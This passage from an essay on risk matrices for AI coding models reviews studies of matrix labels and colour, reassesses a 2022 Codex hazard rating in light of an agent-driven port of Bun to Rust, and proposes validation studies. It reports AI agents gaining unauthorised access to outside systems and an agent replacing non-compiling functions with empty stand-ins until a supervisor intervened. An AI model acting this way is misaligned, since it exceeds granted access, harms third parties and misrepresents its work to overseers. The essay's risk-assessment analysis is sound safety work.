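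The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels on the axes. The researchers told all participants that each step on the scale meant a fivefold increase. Some participants saw the steps labelled 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average comparison score was 7.6 with the plain labels and 10.4 with the fivefold labels, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Most of the effect remained when Sutherland and colleagues removed the questions that people could answer just by reading the fivefold labels.

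This matters for 882E, whose severity numbers and probability letters don't show steps of a factor of ten or more. Writing "1 in 100" beside the letter would probably help readers, but the Codex entries have no such numbers. The results may differ for professionals, since only 359 of the 1,260 participants had used risk matrices before.

Colour is another source of error. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, where Sutherland worked, describes a study in which people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. The leaflet advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. A military manager already has a reason to seek a lower rating, but the study suggests some people would favour changes that cross a colour boundary even without that incentive.

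### The Codex rating four years later

Khlaaf and colleagues gave a 1E rating to help with weapons and aerospace systems because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. They warned that the risk might increase as the model advanced.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for faults. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is not an independent evaluation,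 but anyone can download and try the new version.

Claude's port of Bun removes much of the stated reason for the E (improbable) rating. Codex struggled with work that spanned several modules, whereas Claude translated 1,448 files. Codex also worked mainly in languages such as Python, which programmers seldom use for systems that need the kind of low-level control Bun needs. Nobody could now rate a current model an improbable source of help on the ground that it handles only narrow tasks.

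But the port was tightly specified. The old code defined the required behavior, and a test suite with more than a million checks showed where the new code failed. Sumner also monitored the work and corrected it, for example when Claude was replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. The Codex hazard, by contrast, begins with a high-level description of a weapon or aircraft, and someone who wants to build a missile would rarely have a working program to copy or a complete set of tests.

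The port does not affect the severity rating, because a weapon can kill people whoever writes its software. It also does not show how many hostile groups would try to build one, or whether they could get the materials and test the result. An assessor therefore has good reason to withdraw the E but not enough evidence to choose another letter. Under the Codex rules, a rating of 1D would send the decision to upper management, and a rating of 1C would stop the service.

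The proposed controls are also dated. Limiting helper functions made sense when Codex wrote one function at a time, but it would badly weaken a product that people buy to write whole programs. Rate limits could still slow an attacker, but a government could easily afford a project like Sumner's, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner's account is less informative about the 2B rating for buggy code. He lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one case, Claude copied an off-by-one error from the original program, and a change in the port let real projects trigger it. That resembles the 2022 hazard, except that Claude's task was to copy the original faithfully. Nineteen bugs in one closely supervised project do not give a failure rate for ordinary users.

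OpenAI had retired the original Codex long before 2026, so the model's 1E rating never had to cover Claude. The danger is that someone reuses that rating for a newer model. At the Arnold complex, where a 1E risk counts as Low, approval expires after three years. Approval given in July 2022 would have lapsed in July 2025, ten months before the port.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

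In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. These events can be used to check the six hazard sources from 2022.

In all three published log entries, a person prompts the model or uses its code. None describes a model that runs commands and reaches a system its user never mentioned. The alignment heading is broad enough to cover that case, because it concerns behaviour that departs from the user's intentions. But both hazards that Khlaaf and colleagues list under it are about faulty output: code that repeats a programmer's mistakes and code that only looks correct. Under security, they list malicious or vulnerable suggestions.

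The definition of direct harm comes closer, since one of its examples is an API that helps control a physical system and damages the world around it. An assessor could extend that example to computer networks and rate the severity, but would still need an entry with a trigger and controls, such as limits on the agent's network access.

The analysis also assumed that people would use Codex through an API or Copilot. An agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, before any customer has access. 882E handles this better because its requirement to accept a risk before exposure also applies to tests. Khlaaf's 2023 lists cover only the assessing organisation's own assets, so they would not prompt a team to consider a third party's server.

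It would be unfair to blame the 2022 team for this, because Codex completed text and could not act by itself. Almost any hazard can seem to fit a broad heading in hindsight, so the list should be judged by whether a team using it beforehand would have written down the hazard and a way to control it. A team using the 2022 list to assess an agent would be unlikely to do so unless someone on the team already had the idea. STPA would prompt them more directly, because it requires them to consider when each action the agent can take would be unsafe.

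### What a validation study would have to measure

A validation study would need several independent teams, a shared file of evidence on each hazard, and the 2022 or 2023 tables exactly as published. It should measure agreement separately for severity, probability and the resulting decision. A weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 2B and 2C as minor, although the two ratings lead to different decisions under the Codex rules. To measure agreement on decisions with the 2023 version, the researchers would have to add a decision rule.

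The teams should also search for hazards separately before they rate any. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 20 × 30 ÷ 12 = 50. Together the teams have found 38, so both have missed about 12. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards.

Researchers can test the accuracy of the probability letters by comparing them with later events. By 882E's example numbers, 200 separate hazards rated Probable over one year should lead to between 2 and 20 mishaps. If 60 occurred, the ratings were too low. This check is impossible for Improbable hazards, since 200 of them would produce less than one mishap in 5,000 years. Researchers could test only the estimates for individual steps in those hazards, such as how often a filter fails.

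The study would have to measure the rate of harm before and after each control to see whether a predicted drop from 2B to 2C happens. It would also have to repeat the ratings after major model updates to learn how soon they go out of date.

Finally, researchers should test whether the matrix improves decisions. They could give some managers the risk codes and others a short written summary with expected losses, ask both groups to allocate the same safety budget, and compare how much harm each group prevents. The codes may not lead to better decisions, since an ordinary matrix did not clearly outperform a paragraph of text in the flood experiment.
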